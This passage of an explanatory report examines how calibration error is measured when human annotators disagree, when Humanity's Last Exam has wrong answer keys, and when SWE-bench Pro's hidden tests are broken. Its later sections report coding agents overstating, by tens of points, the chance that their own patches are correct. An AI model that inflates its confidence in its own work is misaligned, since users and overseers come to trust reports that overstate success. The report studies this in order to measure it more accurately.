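Baan and colleagues compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they trained further on SNLI. They also tested RoBERTa after temperature scaling, a common way of correcting overconfidence. A classifier produces a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

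probability of label c = exp(z_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When the temperature T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. The order of the labels doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers usually choose the T that best fits a separate set of labeled items.

To measure how close a model comes to the human votes, Baan and colleagues proposed the distribution calibration error, or DistCE. For each item, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities f and the vote shares π:

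DistCE = ½ Σ_c |f_c − π_c|

It is 0 when the model matches the votes exactly and 1 when the model puts all its probability on labels nobody chose. It doesn't group items into bins, so errors on one item can't cancel errors on another.

| Classifier | Accuracy against majority | ECE | Average DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
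| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

These 2022 results are for a model that is small by today's standards, but the problem with the oracle would arise for any model. The oracle had a worse ECE than RoBERTa, with or without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's miscalibration as measured by ECE but barely improved its DistCE, even though Baan and colleagues gave the method an unrealistic advantage by choosing the temperature, 2.0, on the test items.

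The example scores show how ECE can improve much more than DistCE. If the model gives the parachute item 0.84 for entailment, 0.11 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction, raising the temperature to 2 cuts the DistCE from 0.39 to 0.27. If it gives the headphones item the same three probabilities, but with neutral first and entailment second, the same change raises the DistCE from 0.09 to 0.30, because 93 of 100 people agreed and the model's top probability is now too low. Because the same temperature applies to every item, scaling can reduce the error on one item while increasing it on another. Baan and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real data, where scaling reduced both the number of items with very large errors and the number with almost none.

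### Scoring against one person at random

Another possible remedy is to keep ECE but replace the majority label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw one annotator's vote at random for each item and count the model's answer as correct if it matches. They calculate ECE for each of 100 such draws and average the results. "Entailment" is then correct for the parachute item in about half of the draws, so the oracle's confidence of 50% is right. The oracle's ECE under this scoring approaches zero as the number of items grows.

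Their main result concerns calibrators, the methods such as temperature scaling that adjust a model's confidence after training. Suppose 70% of annotators choose label A on a certain kind of item and 30% choose B. After a majority vote, every one of these items has the label A. A calibrator usually minimizes the log loss, which for these labels is −log p, where p is the model's probability for A. That loss keeps falling until p reaches 1. If the calibrator uses the actual votes, the loss is

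−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Going from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the majority-label loss from 0.36 to 0.01 and raises the other from 0.61 to 1.39. Contested items therefore pull the fitted temperature down when researchers use majority labels. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the model is already more confident on those items than the vote shares justify, Tao and colleagues prove that the temperature ends up lower than the one that fits the votes. For one model on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, the two temperatures were 2.03 and 3.18.

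They first demonstrate the effect on artificial data in which one of three groups of points has a 70–30 split. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the ordinary ECE from 3.25% to 1.11%, so an evaluator with only those labels would have reported an improvement. But the ECE against a random annotator rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

On ChaosNLI, the errors against a random annotator were as follows, in percent.

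| Labels used for temperature scaling | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Majority labels | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Vote shares from 100 people | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| One randomly drawn vote per item | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Majority labels, softened by the model's own average doubt | 4.16 | 2.65 |

Unlike in the artificial example, majority labels helped greatly here. They also reduced the error in the other six combinations of model and data set that Tao and colleagues tried, but usually left much more error than vote shares did. More flexible calibrators did not remove this difference. For RoBERTa-Large, one that could adjust each label separately had an error of 11.55% when fitted to majority labels, slightly worse than plain temperature scaling, and 2.57% when fitted to the votes. Only ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H provide evidence from real people. The other two data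 sets consist of skin images with simulated annotators, who confuse diagnoses at fixed rates regardless of the image.

One vote per item was enough because roughly 1,550 items contribute to a single temperature, so random variation in individual votes averages out. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found the same with 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five people for the severity of cyberbullying. A correction with 12 adjustable numbers worked as well with one rating per comment as with all five. A new evaluation could therefore save on annotation by collecting one rating per item, provided that the rating comes from one individual and is not a majority verdict.

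Tao and colleagues also argue that the error left by majority labels grows as people disagree more. Their proof assumes that the model's confidence depends little on how contested an item is. A model that became less sure on contested items would avoid part of the error. Bisharat and colleagues' results suggest the assumption is realistic, at least for the kind of classifier they trained. The classifier's uncertainty identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than chance.

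Baan and colleagues found that temperature scaling overshot and left RoBERTa less certain than the human annotators, while Tao and colleagues found that their scaled models were still overconfident. Both findings can be true, because Baan and colleagues compared only how spread out the probabilities are, and Tao and colleagues measured whether people agree with the model's answer. If a model gives 63% to entailment on the headphones item, it is less certain than the annotators, 93% of whom chose neutral. It is also badly overconfident, since only 7% of them would accept its answer.

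### More data and the same wrong value

Collecting more items does not solve the problem either. In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) simulated a yes-or-no task in which the correct probability for every input is known, and one model always gave that probability. Leznik then converted the correct probabilities into hard labels by counting anything above one half as "yes", as a majority vote does with two-way vote shares. The perfect model's ECE was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 items, although its variation between runs was about a fifth as large with 10,000. An overconfident model had an ECE of only 0.039, because its probabilities were closer to 0 and 1, and its ECE was lower than the perfect model's in all 1,000 repetitions.

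Leznik's correction keeps the bins but compares each bin's average confidence with its average probability label instead of its share of hard "yes" labels. An item's probability label can be, for example, the share of annotators who said "yes". With this correction, the perfect model scores exactly zero.

Leznik sometimes goes further and treats ECE as wrong whenever the label is a single yes-or-no outcome with a probability behind it. In one example the true probability is 0.51, and Leznik argues that ECE would on average favor a model that gives 0.99 over one that gives 0.51. That doesn't follow, because ECE averages the outcomes within a bin before comparing them with confidence. Over many such items about 51% of the outcomes would be "yes", so the error would be near zero for the model that gives 0.51 and about 0.48 for the one that gives 0.99. Leznik concedes elsewhere in the paper that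 ECE approaches zero for the perfect model when the labels are random draws. The problem in the simulation comes from the threshold, which supports Tao and colleagues' choice to draw votes at random.

### Whether to keep ECE

Tao and colleagues cite Baan and colleagues' critique but keep a version of ECE. They argue that a user typically meets one label at a time, so the error measured against a randomly drawn label describes the overconfidence the user experiences. Leznik also keeps the binned comparison, but with a different label, and notes that this comparison needs only one number per item, whereas DistCE needs the full set of vote shares. Baan and colleagues want to drop the bins as well and check each item separately.

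The oracle does well on DistCE and on both revised versions of ECE, so the argument about the oracle does not decide between them. They differ in how they treat errors that cancel. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to two answers, and 93% of people agree with one and 47% with the other. The average agreement is 70%, so either revised ECE can be zero, but DistCE is at least 0.23 on each item. A company that wants to know how often its users will agree with a model can use the average. A moderator deciding what to do about one comment needs to know whether that comment is contested, which the average doesn't show.

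For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, Tao and colleagues cut the remaining ECE by more than two-thirds by switching from majority labels to vote shares. They also report a Brier score, which does not use bins, for the model's full set of probabilities. Scaling on majority labels lowered this score by 0.113, and using the votes lowered it by only another 0.017. Bisharat and colleagues likewise found that temperature scaling on majority labels closed half of the closable gap to the annotators' distribution, while a correction fitted to the votes closed 67%. On two other data sets, about irony and abusive language, the correction fitted to the votes added nothing. Using the votes as the target therefore improves average calibration, but most of the gain on individual items seems to come from making an overconfident model less confident.

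*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to use the votes item by item. The researchers trained a small network on ChaosNLI to predict how people would vote, then let a RoBERTa model answer only when its probabilities were close to the predicted votes and not too spread out. The model could answer 36% of 312 test items while keeping 90% accuracy, compared with 8% when it relied on its own confidence. The method brought no clear gain on a hate-speech test set from the same source as the training data, where the researchers had far fewer votes per item. Bisharat and colleagues also found no advantage in using disagreement when they sent 30% of comments to human moderators. Choosing the comments by their true level of disagreement worked no better than choosing them by the model's confidence.

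### Noise or lasting differences

All of the revised measures treat the annotators' votes as the right target. That depends on why the annotators disagreed. Take an item on which 70 of 100 people choose A and 30 choose B. Perhaps A is simply correct, and each person has a 30% chance of slipping. If the slips are independent, a majority of a hundred is almost certain to be right, and a model that knows the task well should put nearly 100% on A. Scoring it against a random annotator would then punish it for other people's mistakes. The ordinary ECE would be the better measure here, although with only five annotators the majority would still be wrong on about 16% of such items, much like a faulty answer key. (An evaluator who can estimate how often annotators slip can also correct ECE for it.)

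Alternatively, 70 people may consistently read the item one way and 30 the other. Then 70% is the right confidence that a randomly chosen person will agree with A. Given a particular person's reading, the right confidence that they will agree is close to either 100% or 0%.

The vote counts are the same in both cases, and polling a second group of annotators would not distinguish them, since people who slip 30% of the time would produce another 70–30 split. The steady vote shares in ChaosNLI therefore rule out a fluke of sampling but don't prove that the differences last. The quality checks are more informative. Nie and colleagues rejected about 40% of applicants after a test of five easy items, later blocked others for mistakes on hidden check items, and found that the remaining annotators were right on about 92% of the check items. Slips at that rate could account for the 7 votes against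 the majority on the headphones item, but not for an even split like the one over the parachute. Much of that split may come from how strictly people interpret the word "definitely" in the instructions. If so, a written rule about strictness would settle many of these items, and by the rough test from the first section the disagreement would not be about values.

Researchers could ask the same people again to see whether their answers are stable, or ask for their reasons to see whether the answers are defensible. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain each label they gave and then, in a second round, judge whether each explanation supported its label. They counted a label as an error if it had no valid reason, and counted different labels as real variation if each had one. GPT-4 found the errors better than the other automatic methods they tried,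 but not as well as people did.

Even the full vote shares can hide lasting differences. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one collection of votes may mix several populations and represent none of them well. In the irony data that Bisharat and colleagues used, men and women called nearly the same share of items ironic, 32% and 30%, yet their majorities differed on 26% of the items. Some majorities will differ by chance when the groups of annotators are small, so this figure probably overstates the lasting difference. Training on the combined votes improved the model's fit to both groups, but the fit remained worse for women, and the gap did not shrink. Separate targets for men and women would still miss some differences. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work warning that differences between individual annotators are not fully explained by their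 demographic groups.

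## Humanity's Last Exam before and after its answer key was corrected

Exam questions with one short, checkable answer should avoid most disagreements among annotators. But if the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of how much this matters. It is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In the first results, every model looked extremely overconfident. A year later, researchers at Alibaba checked the questions and answers, fixed the faulty ones they could, and compared models' scores on the original and revised versions.

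### How the exam measures confidence

Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked each model to explain its reasoning, give an answer and state its confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model then compared the answer with the answer key and recorded the stated confidence. If the response didn't state one, the second model recorded 100%.

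Their calibration error resembles ECE, but it squares the difference in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

calibration error = √( Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)² )

Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the result is at least as high as ECE, which is at least as high as the overconfidence gap. A model with a calibration error of 45 points was therefore overconfident by at most 45 points on average.

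GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 points. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% right, with an error of 83. The exam's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, calls such results "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), leaves the phrase about hallucination out of its passage on calibration but still concludes that models fail to recognize when questions exceed their capabilities. That conclusion assumes that the answers marked wrong were wrong.

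### Why hard questions attract wrong keys

Questions went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed them or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. A question with a wrong answer key can easily pass this filter, because correct answers are marked wrong.

Keeping only the questions that stump the models can greatly increase the share with wrong answer keys. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write such a question, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key. Nearly all of these would pass the filter, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 remaining questions. The 3% is hypothetical, but the filter could multiply any initial error rate by as much as five.

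Expert review should then have removed many of the bad questions, but reviewers didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a graduate-level problem. Contributors also competed for $500,000 in prizes, and only questions that the models answered incorrectly were eligible.

Researchers can use the same link to find mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models reason about statistics, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Comparing these with the original materials revealed two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to other questions that the models hadn't seen. When every model fails a question, that is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't show that the key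 is wrong.

### Two estimates of the error rate

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, announced that about 29% of the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, the estimate came from human review and AI analysis.

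Phan and colleagues then had experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. So the choice of rule could explain 7 of the 11 points between their estimate and FutureHouse's. They estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public exam.

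None of these figures is a count of wrong keys, because a dissenting expert may be mistaken and published papers may contradict each other. Some questions also depend on definitions. One asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key lists oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it may be neither a gas nor noble, and that published lists of terrestrial noble gases leave it out. The question writer evidently went by the element's place in the periodic table. That is a poor basis for an exam question, but the disagreement is more about what counts as a noble gas than about a factual error.

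### The repaired exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the answer key. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and approved 668 questions without changes.

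In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to flawed questions while trying to preserve what each one tested. Models proposed further repairs, and in-house experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise that the team lacked.

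Many revisions fixed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. For their comparison, Zhai and colleagues therefore counted a question as revised only if its wording or answer had changed. They limited the comparison to text-only questions and averaged accuracy over five attempts per question. Each pair in the table shows the figure before and after the repairs.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions (%) | Calibration error, revised questions |
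|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
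| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different gains for some models, by up to about one point.)

The table can also be used to estimate how many questions had a flaw that affected scores. If accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the gain on all questions equals the gain on revised questions multiplied by the revised questions' share of the exam. For GPT-5.2, that share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and it is almost exactly the same for four other models. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had their wording or answer changed.

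### How much of the overconfidence came from the exam

On the revised questions, the repairs removed 35 of GPT-5.2's 63 points of calibration error and 32 of Claude Opus 4.6's 59, slightly more than half in each case. Across the seven models, the share of error removed ranged from 39% to 60%.

Most of the measured miscalibration on the whole exam remained after the repairs. They removed a fifth of it for GPT-5.2 (9 of 45 points) and Claude Opus 4.6 (8 of 40), and between an eighth and a fifth for the other models.

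These shares are approximate because squared errors don't add up neatly. The overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, does add up neatly and gives a similar answer. Average confidence on the whole exam hardly changed, so each model's gap must have shrunk by about as much as its accuracy rose, or 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2's gap was originally at most 45 points, so a 10-point reduction is at least 22% of it. The same calculation gives minimum reductions of 12% to 21% for the other models.

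Repairing any faulty questions among the 689 undecided ones could raise these figures. If half are faulty, and repairing them raises accuracy on them by 35 points, as it did on the revised questions, overall accuracy would rise by about another 5 points. That still wouldn't explain most of the remaining error.

The leaderboard also suggests that much of the calibration error comes from the models. In late November 2026, the models in second and third place both had an accuracy of about 46% on the same questions, graded with the same answer key, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. Mistakes in the key may hurt one model a little more than another, but they can hardly explain a 31-point difference.

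### Whether the repairs favored the models

The before-and-after comparison assumes that the new answers are right. Since models helped to flag and repair questions, some corrections may have moved the answer key toward a mistake that the models share. That would raise accuracy and lower calibration error without making the exam better. Models' answers can also help reveal an error in the key when they disagree with it, but not when they make the same mistake.

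Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts and told them to reject doubtful repairs. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, less than four of the other six models gained. This gives some reassurance about favoritism, but little about mistakes that all the models share.

Every model did better on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones, by anything from 1 point for Gemini 3 Pro to 19 for Grok 4.1. GPT-5.2, for example, got 52% of the repaired questions right and about 40% of the unchanged ones, a figure we calculated using the 26% share. The gap may exist because some of the new answers were simply the models' own. It could also result from the exam's original filter, which kept out easy questions unless their keys were wrong. Models would do well on those questions once the keys were fixed. The unchanged questions also include the undecided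 ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys that lower the models' scores. Having experts solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer could help tell these explanations apart.

Some of the improvement came from rewording questions. If a question omits a condition, a model can be marked wrong for correctly answering a reasonable reading of it, even though the key may be correct for the question the author had in mind. In the terms of the first section, this is a criterion mismatch, and adding the missing condition removes it. Zhai and colleagues don't report separate gains for reworded questions and corrected answers, but wrong answers seem to have been the larger problem, at least in some subjects. Among the math items that failed the first stage, the question was sound in more than 92% of cases, while the answer was invalid in 37%. The figures for biology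 and medicine were similar.

### Confidence as a sign of a faulty question

Zhai and colleagues also compared each model's confidence on questions with faulty wording before and after the wording was corrected. Average confidence rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 11.1 points. The researchers suggest that low confidence could help identify noisy or ambiguous questions.

Low confidence could plausibly indicate a flawed question, since a model may notice that a condition is missing or that two conditions contradict each other. But comparing confidence before and after a repair requires the repaired question, and someone looking for faults has only the original. Confidence would help them find faults only if it were lower on flawed questions than on sound but difficult ones, and the change after repair doesn't show that.

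Low confidence also can't reveal a wrong key, because the model isn't given the key. A model that solves the problem correctly should be equally confident whether the key is right or wrong. The abstract of *HLE-Verified* reports a link between confidence and errors in either the question or the answer, but the paper's experiment on confidence covers only faulty questions. A more promising sign of a wrong key is when several models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key. These cases also do the most damage to measured calibration, since each confident answer is marked wrong.

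### When matching errors follow confidence

Even with a correct key, a grader has to judge whether an answer matches it. This step causes the length bias that Santilli and colleagues found, in which some scoring rules and some confidence measures both favor short answers.

If the answer key is "Paris", one model might answer "Paris" and another "The capital of France is the city of Paris". ROUGE-L F1, a common word-overlap score, is 1 for the first answer but only 0.2 for the second, because eight of its nine words aren't in the key. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the second answer is marked wrong. If confidence is measured as the probability of the whole answer, and each model gave every word a probability of 0.9, confidence is 0.90 for the short answer and 0.39 for the long one. Confidence then appears to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, although both answers are right and differ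 only in length.

Santilli and colleagues tested this by using answer length alone as a measure of uncertainty. It did about as well as established methods when answers were graded by word overlap or similar scores, but came last when a language model graded them. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with these labels best. Grading errors make discrimination look better than it is if confident answers are more likely to pass by mistake, and worse if they are more likely to fail by mistake. Wrong keys on Humanity's Last Exam probably make it look worse, because they fail models on questions that the models can solve.

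The exam uses a language-model judge, so length should matter less there. Santilli and colleagues warn that such a judge's grades and a model's stated confidence might still share other biases, for example from writing style, but they didn't test this.

Errors in matching answers to the key can also be harmless. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a language model graded 500 answers, of which 286 matched the key or an accepted alternative exactly. The researchers reviewed the other 214 by hand and confirmed all but four of the judge's decisions. They corrected two of those four, a right answer that had failed because of a faulty key and an answer that had passed despite incorrect extra information. The ECE of the tested model's stated confidence stayed at 0.19, since two corrections in opposite directions could hardly have changed it. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast,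 the repairs affected about a quarter of the text-only questions and raised the models' accuracy on them by 30 to 40 points.

### Current scores

Models have improved greatly since the exam came out. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, answering 55.5% of the 2,158 text-only questions correctly. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which includes questions with images, the top score in late November was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39.

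Faulty questions matter more as scores rise. Even 12 points of improvement would have left GPT-4o with a calibration error above 75, so the early finding that models were far too confident holds up. But a model that knew every answer and was rightly certain of it would get only the unchanged 74% of the questions right, assuming their keys are all correct, plus some of the flawed ones. Before the repairs, the models in the table scored between a sixth and two-fifths of what they scored on those flawed questions afterward. At those rates, the model's total would be roughly 78% to 84%, and it would wrongly appear overconfident by 16 to 22 points.

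Scale Labs expects leading models to reach this "noise ceiling". In September 2026, it announced a new version of HLE-Rolling, an edition of the exam that the Center for AI Safety keeps correcting. The new version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so comparing calibration between the two editions won't isolate the effect of the corrections.

### Errors and disagreements look alike

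The overconfidence that the repairs removed seems to have been mostly grader error. This is partly because Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in fields where experts can reliably settle what is correct, and left the 689 most contested questions undecided. Disagreements over what counts as a good answer are more likely to be among those questions, where the comparison can't measure them.

Some of the repairs are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asks how often the target should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two roles use slightly different calculations on the hardware and the results can differ by tiny amounts. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer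 who had measured the rate on a real machine could reasonably defend the original. They also changed the answer to a medical question about which part of the brainstem is damaged when one of the nerves that move the eye is completely paralyzed. The original answer named the wrong part, which they treat as a plain mistake. Under the old key, a model that confidently gave both new answers would have been marked wrong on both, and each would have raised its calibration error by the same amount, even though one of the old answers was debatable and the other was mistaken.

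## Coding agents judged by hidden tests and by maintainers

Code should be easier to grade than exam answers, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Benchmarks for coding agents usually take a bug or missing feature from a real project's history and give the agent the code from before a developer fixed the bug or added the feature. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the evaluator runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, usually written by the original developer. These hidden tests should give the same result every time, but they reflect one developer's idea of the finished work. The maintainers who decide what goes into the project also care about things that no test checks.

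### Confidence before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues studied 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of this kind whose solutions change on average 107 lines across four files. The first section gave their results for finished repairs, but they also collected estimates at other points. One agent read the project before any work began and could not run code. Another judged the work when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were complete. After the work, one reviewer estimated whether the patch was correct, and a second had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. All these agents ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch.

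The table shows the overconfidence gap at each point, in percentage points, measured against pass rates of 35%, 22% and 27%.

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| A quarter of the way through | 32 | 65 | 31 |
| Halfway | 28 | 58 | 10 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 12 | 45 | −10 |
| After the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
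| After the work, looking for bugs first | 26 | 40 | 20 |

(After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, which is 38 points above 35%. The table has 39 because of rounding.)

Every row uses the same hidden-test verdicts. Faulty tests, or differences between the model's standards and the tests' standards, should therefore add about the same amount to every figure in a column, unless a change in the question also changed what the model counted as success. But Claude's gap ranged from 37 to −10. Much of that variation must come from the model's assessment of the work rather than from the grading.

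Doubts that appeared during the work did not help predict which runs would fail. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about equally in successful and failed runs, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on when agents should ask for help, suggests that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. This can explain at most part of the overconfidence here, because the estimates made before any work were about as inflated as those made after it. Gemini's average before the work was 99%. A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points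 higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets.

Discrimination was poor throughout, though slightly better before the work (0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude) than after it (0.58, 0.51 and 0.55), even though the reviewers could see the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task involving a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent that had seen only the project gave a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of an exact name used inside the browser engine. The reviewer found the logic of the finished patch sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in discrimination could be due to chance, as Claude's 0.64 has a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.78.

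### What looking for bugs adds

The gap shrank by 13 to 15 points when the reviewer was asked to look for bugs first. The reviewer may have found real faults and lowered its estimates mostly for bad patches, or the request may have led it to lower its estimates for all patches. A general drop also improves calibration when estimates start out too high, but it doesn't help a user decide which patches to trust.

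To tell the two apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for passing and failing patches. GPT's estimates fell 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones, so the request did little more than subtract a constant. The drops were 5 and 18 points for Gemini, and 8 and 16 for Claude. Discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, but fell from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT. The request therefore seems to have added information for Gemini and Claude, although neither difference was statistically significant.

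One of the faults it uncovered was in a patch for Open Library, an online book catalog. The patch was supposed to make a new book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%. The patch failed the hidden tests. The first reviewer's 85% was an epistemic error, because the identifier would never have appeared and the patch would have failed by any reasonable definition of success.

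Other failures are harder to classify because the model may have been estimating whether a patch was correct, not whether it would pass the hidden tests. The prompt excerpts quoted in the first section ask only about "success" or whether the patch is "correct", and don't mention hidden tests. Kaddour and colleagues describe coding tasks as having "objective success criteria (tests pass or fail)". Being correct and passing the tests are equivalent if the tests accept every correct patch and no others, but the tests in SWE-bench Pro often reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones.

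### Three broken tasks in ten

OpenAI once recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark with faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and based on their judgments, 249 (34.1%) were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

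The faults fall into four groups, and they don't all affect measured confidence in the same direction.

| Fault | Likely effect on verdicts | Effect on the overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details of the code that the task never specified | Working patches fail | Widens it |
| The task description omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Patches that follow the description fail | Widens it |
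| The description is misleading or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the description fail | Widens it |
| The tests barely check the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass | Narrows it |

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes tests that reject correct code and tests that accept incorrect code. In one project, a developer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". Someone later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so an agent that writes the operator correctly fails. In another project, the task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass. The post reports that lenient tests were very common. A commenter who had audited the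 whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which is lower than OpenAI's figures.

As with the factual questions in the first section, failing a working patch is a grader error if the criterion is doing what the task asked, and a criterion mismatch if the criterion is passing these particular tests. Neither case involves much value disagreement. Few people would argue that a patch should fail because its author didn't guess a function's name, and including the name in the task description would resolve the problem.

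### How much the broken tasks could explain

The audit puts an upper limit on how much of Kaddour and colleagues' gaps came from the benchmark. If 30 of their 100 tasks were broken, and the tests wrongly failed sound work by the agent on all 30, the true success rate would be 30 points higher than the pass rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it would be 65% instead of 35%, and the gap would shrink from 38 points to 8. With the engineers' higher figure of 34.1%, the gap would shrink to 4 points.

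| Model | Original gap | All broken tasks hid sound work (30%) | All broken tasks hid sound work (34.1%) | Same success rate on broken and other tasks (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 25 | 21 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 22 |

So on the most generous assumption, faulty tasks could explain all of Claude's overconfidence and most of GPT's, but Gemini's confidence would still be 21 points too high.

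That assumption is very generous, because it requires the agents to have done perfect work on the broken tasks while failing many of the others. The last column uses the more plausible assumption that the agents did sound work equally often on broken and sound tasks. If no broken task passed, all 35 of GPT's passes came from the 70 sound tasks, a success rate of 50%. Applying that rate to all 100 tasks leaves a gap of 23 points. By this estimate, the broken tasks explain 15 of GPT's 38 points, 9 of Gemini's 55 and 12 of Claude's 34.

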